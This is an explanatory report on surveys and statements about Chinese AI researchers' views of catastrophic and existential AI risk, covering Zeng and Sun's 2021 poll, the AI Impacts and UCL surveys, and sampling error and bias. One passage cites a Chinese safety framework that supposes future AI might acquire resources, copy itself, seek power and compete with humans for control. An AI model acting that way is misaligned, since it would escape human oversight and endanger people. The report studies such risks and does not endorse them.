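# What Chinese AI researchers think about AI risk: the surveys, the interviews and how far they can be trusted

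## The people surveyed and the four kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn what AI researchers in China think about the dangers of AI from a few polls, some interviews and a larger body of public statements, most of it from 2021 or later. The questions resemble those asked of Western researchers: whether advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control, whether governments should regulate AI or pause its development, and whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to use. China and the United States lead the world in building such models, so arguments about AI policy in either country often rely on claims about what the other's scientists believe.

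In this report, "researchers in China" are people of any nationality who do AI research or engineering in mainland China. "Chinese-educated researchers" took their first degree in China and may now work anywhere, including at American companies that compete with Chinese ones. A survey that records only where respondents studied will group a Chinese-educated engineer in San Francisco with one in Hangzhou, although they live under different governments.

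Researchers in China work in universities, state-backed laboratories and companies. Beijing's Tsinghua and Peking universities lead the academic field. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science), heads a Tsinghua institute whose undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, supplies people to some of the leading start-ups (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed nonprofit that opened in 2018, was among the first organisations in China to build large language models (Logogram, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*). Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, trains its own models and runs a large platform for testing other developers' models. The best-known company laboratories belong to DeepSeek,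 Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance (the Doubao assistant), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). People move easily between these settings. Zhipu's chief scientist, who has spent about twenty years at Tsinghua, said at a January 2026 panel that the company spun out of the university's research in 2019 (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

The company engineers build systems that narrowly trail the American ones. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes a general manager at Alibaba's cloud business who put the lag at "100 days". An Alibaba manager has reason to understate the lag, but *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index also had the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

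Singer and colleagues describe the academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the Chinese leadership. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the advisory body that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms call for AI to stay under human control at all times. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. He also led one of the polls, so he was measuring opinion in a debate in which he is a prominent voice.

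Both sides of the argument over whether China would ever slow AI development cite such people. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to help pace the industry, which raised the question of what Beijing would do. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, quotes Yao, Xue and Zeng as signs that China would coordinate. In December 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that Gao Wen, a laboratory director and member of a national advisory committee on AI, had rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum, saying "Development is paramount." Xue Lan moderated that session. Quotations can be found to support either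 conclusion, so finding out which view is common requires some kind of count.

### The risks in question

The terms that pollsters and researchers use for the worst outcomes differ in scope. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse. Existential risk, a narrower term, is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. If terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. A respondent could therefore reasonably rate catastrophic risk high and existential risk close to zero.

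Loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控) is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could lead to an existential disaster, but so could people misusing an AI that obeys them perfectly. China's internet regulator included the idea in an official safety framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters would not rule out that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with humans for control. The phrase can also refer to much smaller problems. Guidelines that Chinese regulators issued in May 2026 for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, list "operational loss of control" next to ordinary security problems such as tampered training data. Translation is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan*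 (安全) covers both "safety" and "security".

Open-weight release means publishing a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer may still keep the training data and much of the method private. Hajdari's comparison of open models to a recipe with every ingredient and measurement therefore goes too far for open-weight models. Critics worry that users can modify and pass on a model with little oversight. Defenders reply that outsiders can inspect it and use it for their own protection. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models this way, so when Chinese engineers are asked about open release, many are judging their own employer's strategy.

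### Four kinds of evidence

Polls run inside China come closest to reaching Chinese AI researchers, but they also show how hard those researchers are to survey. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, posted a 13-question survey on a public platform from May to July 2021 and spread the link through WeChat, China's main messaging app. They kept 1,032 valid responses. About 14 percent came from AI scholars and another 15 percent from AI developers, whom they counted separately. The rest came from scientists in other fields, humanities scholars and people in other occupations, so results for the full sample mostly reflect the views of people outside AI. The respondents are also a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so their answers can't be assumed to represent a wider group.

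International surveys of researchers, the second kind of evidence, usually begin with a list, such as everyone who published at a leading machine learning conference in a given year. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. The survey team draws the people it invites from the list, so it knows how many it invited and can report a response rate, the share who answered. A survey shared through an open link has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an international survey of machine learning researchers that also compares their answers with those of the American public. Researchers in China make up a small part of such surveys, and a conference list leaves out engineers who do not publish.

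The third kind of evidence is polls of students. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li polled students at elite Chinese universities about the risks of AI for a 2024 article in China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Students are easier to reach than engineers at DeepSeek, and some will take jobs like theirs in a few years. Others will go into banking or move abroad, and even those who stay may change their minds once a company pays them to build AI.

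Interviews and public statements are the fourth kind of evidence. They are the largest in volume but provide no percentages. An interviewer can ask why respondents hold a view and notice when they understand a term differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a professor from China among its participants and describes the data on international perspectives as limited. After attending the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues reported what laboratory leaders and people close to the regulators had told them, mostly without names or numbers.

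Public statements at least have named sources. The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* (2026) lists senior figures from Tencent, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot among those at the January panel, which a Tsinghua laboratory hosted. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries excerpts of Zeng's interview with a commentator from the Communist Party's main newspaper. Some collections, such as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), put passages from official standards next to remarks by individual scientists. Because they mix text drafted by committees with personal opinions, these collections show what people can say in public more reliably than what researchers believe. Logogram's essay argues that the scientists' remarks are some indication of what they believe, because experts have considerable leeway on subjects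 where the leadership has not settled its position.

### Margin of error and bias

When a poll does produce a percentage, the usual measure of its precision is the margin of error, the range around the figure that chance alone would explain. At the customary 95 percent confidence level the formula is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where *p* is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of respondents. The square root gives the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole group. Multiplying by 1.96 widens that distance so that about 95 random samples in 100 would land within it.

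Suppose a survey reaches 25 researchers in China and 400 elsewhere, all drawn at random. Ten of the 25, or 40 percent, favour a pause in AI development. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 19 percentage points, so the true share could lie anywhere from about 21 to 59 percent. Among the 400 others, 55 percent favour a pause, with a margin of 5 points. The margin for the difference between the two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, about 20 points. The 15-point gap is smaller than that, so the survey doesn't establish that researchers in China are less keen on a pause. Halving a group's margin would take four times as many respondents from that group, because the sample size is under the square root.

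The margin-of-error formula assumes that participants were chosen at random. For Zeng and Sun's 1,032 responses, it gives a margin of about 3 points at most, but that figure means little because they recruited respondents through an open link and personal networks. Bias, the error that comes from having the wrong mix of people, does not shrink as the sample grows, so a large convenience sample can be less reliable than a small random one.

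A large survey can be less accurate than a small one if its respondents are less representative. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys from the first half of 2021, which estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the count compiled by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May it estimated 70 percent when the true figure was 53 percent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. The smallest, from the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000 respondents per round and was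 about 4 points off in mid-May. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and lent tablets to people without internet at home. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses were no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

They explain the collapse by splitting the error of any survey into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N−n)/n) × σ

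Here *N* is the size of the whole population, *n* is the number who answered, and σ measures how much people differ on the question. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between whether a person's answer ends up in the data and what that answer is. In a random sample, ρ stays close to zero. If vaccinated people are slightly more likely to respond, ρ moves away from zero, and the second factor multiplies the resulting error. With 250,000 answers from roughly 255 million American adults, that factor is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 moves the estimate by 16 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly.

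Random selection does not remove the problem entirely, because people can decline to take part. Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* warns that even random samples can carry a lot of bias because of who is willing or able to respond. Nonresponse bias occurs when those who answer think differently from those who do not. A low response rate leaves more room for it but does not prove that it is there. Someone who already worries about AI may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about its dangers, while someone who finds the subject politically awkward may be less likely to, and these tendencies push the result in opposite directions.

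Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ for vaccination surveys because the CDC had the true vaccination rate. Nobody has a true figure for what AI researchers in China believe, so we can only infer the size, and even the direction, of the bias in these polls from how the pollsters found their respondents and who never saw the questions.

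## The 2021 Chinese survey on strong AI and existential risk

Zeng and Sun's poll comes closest to a count of what researchers in China think about existential risk. Of its 1,032 respondents, 298 worked in AI (146 scholars and 152 developers), 282 in other natural sciences, 55 in the humanities and social sciences, and 397 in other occupations. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions.

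Most respondents came through the open link, but BAAI and three professional societies, including the China Computer Federation, invited 63 experts who held fellowships or similar honours from them. Zeng and Sun report this group's answers separately. Huang Tiejun, who then ran BAAI, joined the early discussions about the survey and helped the team reach the other organisations.

The team published the results in March 2023, nearly two years after the poll and four months after ChatGPT came out. They argue that the delay is an advantage because few people discussed human-level AI in 2021, so respondents were giving their own thoughts rather than repeating a public debate. That is plausible, but the respondents had not yet used the systems that many of them now work with, and their views in 2021 may be a poor guide to their views in 2026.

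### What the respondents said

Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both AI that matches humans in every aspect of intelligence and superintelligence, which surpasses them in every aspect. More than 76 percent of the AI scholars and developers thought people could achieve strong AI, and the other groups answered similarly. The table compares the honours group's answers with the whole sample's on four other questions.

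| Statement | All respondents | Honours group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% (44 of 61) |
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% (49 of 62) |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.35% (43 of 62) |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | about 69% | 75.81% (47 of 62) |

Zeng and Sun give only percentages, so the counts in brackets are inferred. These counts are the only whole numbers that produce those percentages in a group of 63 or fewer. The full-sample figures for the two coexistence questions are approximate because the report gives 68.51 and 68.99 percent in one passage and swaps them in another, but the difference is too small to matter.

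Respondents who worked in AI were somewhat less worried than the rest. The report says that a "relatively higher" share of those outside AI believed in the existential risk, but its text does not give the size of the gap. With groups of 298 and 734 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 percentage points even in a random sample. AI scholars, developers and natural scientists were also more likely than humanities scholars and people in other occupations to say that strong AI will never arrive. Someone who believes that may answer no to the risk question for that reason alone, however dangerous they think the technology would be.

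### The fears behind the answers

Zeng and Sun also asked respondents to describe the risks in their own words. Respondents most often wrote that strong AI would be uncontrollable and might therefore challenge or even destroy humanity. Many others wrote about unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, and unfairness. Some feared that machines would rule or enslave people, which would count as an existential disaster even if everyone survived.

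The honours group gave more specific reasons, including the lack of any trustworthy guarantee, the possibility that AI would become self-aware, and the difficulty of constraining its behaviour. Some expected it to compete with humans for resources, or to attack people who did not share its ideology. Several of these reasons resemble arguments made by Western writers on AI risk, so the concern in China went beyond job losses and harmful online content. Zeng and Sun rank the free-text answers by frequency but publish no counts, so the size of uncontrollability's lead is unknown.

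### Dangerous, but worth building

A majority of respondents probably both saw an existential risk and wanted strong AI developed, though the published numbers don't prove it. Zeng and Sun do not report how many people gave both answers, but their percentages correspond to 706 people who saw the risk and 796 who favoured development, in a sample of 1,032. At least 470 people (706 + 796 − 1,032), or 46 percent, must therefore have given both answers, and at most 68 percent could have. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 53 percent.

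The benefits respondents listed partly explain this. When Zeng and Sun asked what good strong AI would do, 73 percent named something positive, 4 percent said that it had no benefits, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms were greater, and 23 percent left the question blank. The most common answer was that machines would raise productivity by replacing or extending human abilities. Respondents also mentioned a more convenient life and sparing humans dangerous work. Some of the honours group hoped that strong AI would help prevent natural disasters, improve humanity's chances of survival and explore the universe. For someone with those hopes, not building strong AI is also an existential risk.

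Another explanation is that respondents thought people could manage the danger. Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, took this view in an October 2023 report. Its summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, describes a survey whose respondents saw existential risks but still wanted the technology developed, "suggesting that they think the risks are controllable". The answers about coexistence offer some support for this. By the same arithmetic, at least 37 percent of respondents said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with humans. Some added that harmony would depend mainly on how humans behaved.

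But Zeng and Sun did not ask whether the risks were controllable, and uncontrollability was the fear respondents mentioned most. People can favour development for other reasons, such as believing that the danger is remote, that the gains are worth it, or that somebody will build strong AI anyway.

Huang Tiejun has publicly expressed both views. According to Logogram, he has warned about advanced AI for years, but when an interviewer asked whether pushing capabilities conflicted with safety, he replied that one should build stronger shields, not blunt the spear. He has also called for spending as much effort on the risks as on development, while doubting that anyone would. Logogram adds that BAAI, his own institution, has not been a major producer of safety research, so it hasn't put his position into practice. Huang helped with outreach for the poll, but his remarks don't show what its respondents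 thought.

Respondents may also have found it easier to support developing strong AI because they expected it to be far off. They chose 2050 more often than any other date for its arrival, and the next most common answer was after 2120. Because of those distant answers, Zeng and Sun call the forecasts somewhat later than the ones in a survey done outside China. The honours group also answered a question about the highest animal level that "autonomous AI", meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, could reach by 2030. The percentages imply that 13 of 62 chose the fruit fly and 10 the rat. Only 3 expected it to reach the human level by then, while 17 thought that autonomous AI would not arrive before 2030.

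The survey's definition of strong AI covered both human-level AI and superintelligence, so a respondent could also have been thinking of superintelligence when answering the question about existential risk and of a capable assistant when answering the question about development. The development question mentioned no conditions, so a person who wanted strong AI in fifty years after extensive safety work would have given the same answer as one who wanted it as soon as possible.

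The combination also appears among the general public. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, argues that trust in AI need not reduce awareness of its risks and calls the mixture "vigilant trust". Because the survey was of the public and not of AI researchers, it shows only that the two attitudes often go together in China.

### Are the most eminent experts more worried?

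The honours group's 72.13 percent is higher than the overall 68.41 percent, and it would be easy to conclude that China's leading AI scientists worry more than everyone else. The group is too small for that. If 44 of 61 people said yes, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7213 × 0.2787 / 61) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points, which gives a range from 61 to 83 percent. The overall figure is well inside it. Three different answers would have been enough to reverse the order, since 41 of 61 is 67 percent. And because these experts came by invitation from four organisations, the calculation covers only chance and not any bias in who received an invitation or accepted it.

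Zeng and Sun also describe the honours group as clearly more likely than average to say that humans are willing to coexist with strong AI. Here too, the gap of about 7 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 11.

About 64 percent of the 55 humanities and social science scholars wanted people to develop strong AI, compared with 77 percent of the whole sample. Zeng and Sun attribute the difference to these scholars' greater concern about ethics and safety. The margin of error for a group of that size is about 13 points, roughly as large as the gap, so the difference may be real, but the group is too small to confirm it.

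### What a yes leaves out

The 68 percent figure is the share of respondents who said that strong AI poses an existential risk, which is easy to misread as the share who expect AI to destroy humanity. Respondents could say this even if they considered the outcome very unlikely, just as most people would agree that flying carries a risk of death but still fly.

A low score on a question about risk may mean that people think the event is unlikely, or that they would not mind if it happened. Tanibe (2026), who surveyed the Japanese public about the use of data in AI development, therefore asked about likelihood and badness separately. Nearly everyone would agree that human extinction is bad, but there may be exceptions. Logogram recounts that in 2015 Huang hoped humanity might merge into the evolution of a machine "superbrain", and someone with that hope might not count the end of humanity in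 its present form as a loss. Zeng and Sun's question does not show how likely respondents think extinction is.

We can model each respondent as having a probability *p* in mind and a personal threshold *t*, the smallest chance they would call a risk. They say yes when *p* is at least *t*. The poll counts the yes answers but records neither *p* nor *t*.

Zeng and Sun would have published the same 68.41 percent whether the people who said yes thought disaster was unlikely or very likely. If all 706 of them had put the chance at 1 percent and everyone else had put it at zero, the average across the sample would have been 0.7 percent. If the 706 had put it at 90 percent instead, the average would have been about 62 percent.

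The same doubt applies to differences between groups. Engineers might say yes less often than other people because they think disaster is less likely, or because they only call something a risk once its probability is fairly high. In the second case, the two groups could agree about the probability and still produce the gap that Zeng and Sun found.

This makes comparisons with Western polls unreliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which argues that a survey of 2,778 AI researchers may have leaned toward alarm, says the headlines that followed reported that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 68 percent figure from the Chinese poll doesn't conflict with that result, because a person who puts the chance at 5 percent could truthfully have answered yes. The two results don't show whether researchers in China are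 more or less worried.

A closer Western counterpart is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure doesn't show how likely the experts think a catastrophe is, either. Someone may think researchers should worry about a one-in-a-thousand disaster because the stakes are so high.

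Chinese institutions also distinguish between whether a risk exists and how likely it is. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter issue, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term. The think tank's analysts could have answered yes to Zeng and Sun's question and still put most of their effort into other problems.

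### Later polls of AI practitioners

Later Chinese surveys could have asked for probabilities, but they mostly cover other questions or other people. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports a poll that Zeng and Sun's institute ran that year on the proposed six-month pause. Corvino and Li polled students in 2024. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("An analysis of Chinese citizens' awareness of and attitudes towards AI"), used a national survey of scientific literacy among citizens in general. They cite earlier findings that highly educated people support AI more, while older people and workers in traditional industries are more anxious about it. Some of the optimism among AI researchers may therefore come with their education.

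A limited search in Chinese for material from 2024 to 2026 found no poll of AI practitioners that gave usable numbers on these risks. It may have missed one by the China Computer Federation, Tencent's research institute or a university.

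## International surveys that include Chinese researchers

Teams outside China have asked AI researchers how likely a disaster is, which Zeng and Sun did not, and their respondents included researchers with Chinese degrees or Chinese employers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published machine learning papers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a wider range of AI researchers in 2024. Most of the published results, though, include the Chinese answers only in an average for Asia or the whole world.

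The two teams also classify respondents differently. AI Impacts reports results by the country of a respondent's first degree, so its Chinese figures cover researchers educated in China, while UCL asked where people work and so identifies researchers working there.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey. It went to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal article, October 2025) covers the next two rounds. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences and received 738 responses. The 2023 survey expanded to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people answered,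 about 15 percent of those reached.

About 31 percent of the 2016 respondents whose backgrounds the team looked up had studied in Asia as undergraduates. China and the United States supplied more respondents than any other country that year. In 2023, the share who had studied in Asia was 39 percent (624 of 1,609) among people who answered the main question about timing and whose region the team knew. The article on the later rounds doesn't separate China's results from those of the rest of Asia, which includes India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

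Several questions concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them. To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave many questions to only a random subset of participants, so the number of answers varies between results.

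### Who expects human-level AI sooner

Chinese-educated and American-educated researchers differ most clearly on timing. Each respondent gave three points on a forecast, such as the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

In 2016 that moment was 45 years away for the whole sample. It was 28 years away for respondents who had studied in China and 76 for those who had studied in the United States. The figures for Asia and North America, 30 and 74 years, were almost the same. To see whether the gap came from differences in age or standing, Grace and colleagues ran a regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form it was

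log(years until HLMI) = a + b × (studied in North America) + other factors

where the other factors included gender, citations, years since starting a PhD and the wording of the question. They estimated *b* at 1.05, and *e* to the power of 1.05 is about 2.9. A respondent who had studied in North America therefore expected to wait nearly three times as long as an otherwise similar one who had studied in Asia, with a 95 percent range of 1.9 to 4.3 times. Neither seniority nor citations made a detectable difference. European-educated respondents fell in between, at about 1.7 times the Asian wait, so there was no single Western forecast.

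The size of the gap also depended on the job. Both the Asian-educated and the North American-educated respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks in about 10 years. For retail sales, the Asian-educated group said 10 years and the North American-educated group 20. For the automation of every occupation, the Asian-educated group said 104 years and the North American-educated group 169. If the Asian-educated researchers had expected everything in AI to happen sooner, their truck-driving forecasts should have been earlier too.

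Asian-educated respondents again expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American-educated ones in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they put it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This gap is not directly comparable with the 44 years between Asia and North America in 2016, because "everyone else" includes Europeans, who had been closer to the Asian figure from the start, and because all the forecasts had shortened. The whole sample gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, fourteen months later. Because forecasts can change that much so quickly, the 2023 dates are a poor guide to what the same researchers expect now.

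### Why Zeng and Sun found later dates

Zeng and Sun described their Chinese respondents' forecasts as somewhat later than those in a survey done elsewhere, whereas Chinese-educated researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave much earlier dates than American-educated ones. Differences in the surveys' years, definitions and samples explain most of the contradiction.

| Survey | Fielded | What had to arrive | Date |
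|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), everyone | 2012–13 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Same survey, most-cited AI authors | 2012–13 | Same | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, everyone | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Same survey, studied in China | 2016 | HLMI | 2044 |
| Same survey, studied in the United States | 2016 | HLMI | 2092 |
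| Zeng and Sun, everyone | 2021 | Strong AI | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, everyone | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |

All of the dates except Zeng and Sun's mark an even chance of arrival. Theirs is the answer that respondents chose most often.

Whether Zeng and Sun's respondents expected human-level AI earlier or later than foreign respondents depends on the foreign survey. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040, ten years before Zeng and Sun's 2050. But only one of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, gave 2040. The other three gave 2048 or 2050. Zeng and Sun's date was 11 years earlier than that of the whole sample in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and 42 years earlier than that of its American-educated respondents.

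The two Chinese results are also close to each other. Chinese-educated respondents in 2016 expected an even chance of HLMI within 28 years, and the most common answer in Zeng and Sun's poll was 29 years from 2021. The match is partly luck, because the most common answer can differ a good deal from the median. Zeng and Sun's respondents were split, with "after 2120" the second most common answer, so their median could be well after 2050.

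The surveys also define the machine differently. Müller and Bostrom, whose survey gave the earliest date of the foreign surveys, set the easiest standard. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues deliberately set a harder standard, every task, and noted that surveys with easier standards should produce earlier dates. Zeng and Sun's strong AI is also a hard standard, and may seem harder still to people who think intelligence includes self-awareness.

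Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents did not work in AI, while everyone in the AI Impacts surveys had published at a leading venue. This difference does not obviously explain why Zeng and Sun's respondents gave later dates, because those who did work in AI were more likely than the humanities scholars to say that strong AI would never arrive. The AI Impacts surveys also included Chinese-educated researchers working abroad, whose views may differ from those of colleagues who stayed in China.

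Differences in wording that shouldn't matter can move forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given probability of existing, and the other half for the probability that it would exist by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Respondents asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automatable gave dates about 70 years later. Wording alone could easily produce a ten-year gap like the one between Müller and Bostrom's survey and Zeng and Sun's, which asked different questions.

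In the AI Impacts surveys, Chinese-educated researchers expected human-level AI sooner than American-educated ones in 2016, and the regional pattern persisted in later rounds. This result is stronger than Zeng and Sun's comparison with a foreign survey, which doesn't count against it, because people from every region answered the same questions in the same weeks.

### How likely a catastrophe is

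The AI Impacts surveys also asked respondents to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. Sixty-eight percent considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49 percent in 2016.

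The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in each group, whether respondents had studied in Asia, North America or elsewhere. The Asian-educated group was more optimistic about other outcomes than the North American group. It gave 15 percent to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10 percent, and 10 percent to an outcome that was bad on balance, compared with 15 percent.

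Separately from its question about HLMI, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent among Asian-educated respondents and 5 percent among both North American-educated and European-educated respondents. These figures suggest that Asian researchers do not dismiss existential risk, but two features of the data make this evidence weaker than it looks.

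The gap between the median answers from Asia and the West could come from a small shift in responses, because people give probabilities in round numbers. If most answers are 5 or 10 percent, the median is one or the other, and a small change in the mix can double it. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question. When it asked about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, so the median was below 10. When it asked about people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same thing, 51 percent did, so the median was at least 10. That difference could be chance. It is also illogical, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be likelier than the broader event. Grace and colleagues say only that region affected the answers "somewhat".

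The other problem is that the median for Asia doesn't show the median for China. Suppose half of the Asian-educated respondents had studied in China, and 70 percent of that half gave an answer below 10 percent. If fewer than 30 percent of the other half did the same, the median for Asia would still be at least 10 percent, yet the Chinese-educated researchers could have had the same 5 percent median as the North Americans. The Chinese-educated median could equally have been well above the Asian one. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so someone could work out the Chinese median if the files record countries.

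### Objections to the AI Impacts questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

His objection fits the question about outcomes best, because it told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The 5 percent is therefore a conditional probability, the chance of disaster if the machines arrive. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker AI, the overall chance is

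chance of an extremely bad outcome = chance that HLMI ever arrives × chance of that outcome if it does

Someone who thinks HLMI has a 40 percent chance of ever arriving, and puts the risk at 5 percent if it does, believes the overall risk is 2 percent. This matters for any comparison with China, because some of Zeng and Sun's respondents thought strong AI would never exist.

But the three questions about extinction came without this assumption, and the answers were as high or higher, so the assumption can't be the main reason for the 5 percent. A broader version of Dietterich's objection is harder to test. People may take extinction more seriously after answering a series of questions about machines that outperform everyone.

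O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the main paper on the UCL survey, that asking for probabilities treats researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and conceals how unsure they are and how much they disagree. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series.

Grace and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of their questions to measure its effect, and they accept that the large effects they found are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was put. People with technical training may be less affected by wording, but nobody has shown that it has no effect on them. A probability that changes so easily with wording is only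 a rough indication of concern.

The team is more confident about who took part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and offered $50, so that people without strong views had a reason to answer. Only about 10 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fifty-five percent said that other people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, which would be surprising if most of the sample were alarmed about AI. However, respondents who had thought more about the issue gave a median of 9 percent for extinction, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little, so overrepresenting interested people would raise the overall result. The invitations also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what the questions would be.

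### The UCL survey and the 3 percent

The UCL team used a larger list than AI Impacts, with looser criteria for inclusion. It contained 165,226 people who had posted AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on a preprint server, a website where researchers share work before a journal accepts it. The list included people who apply AI in other sciences, social scientists who study AI, and company engineers who rarely publish in journals. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed an English-only questionnaire to a random 99,516 of these people and received 4,260 usable responses.

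Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they work, 8 percent, or about 300 people, said China. This is consistent with the team's count of 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of whom were in China or India. That is about 430 people, which would leave around 130 for India.

Three hundred respondents would be enough to show a large difference between researchers in China and everyone else, if they were randomly selected. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points on an evenly split question. But O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' worries by gender, employer and attitudes, not by country, so their results describe an international group in which Chinese respondents are a small minority.

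Eighty-seven percent of that group thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The largest categories among the 3,718 replies were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology", and that the debate about AI safety puts too much weight on speculative dangers.

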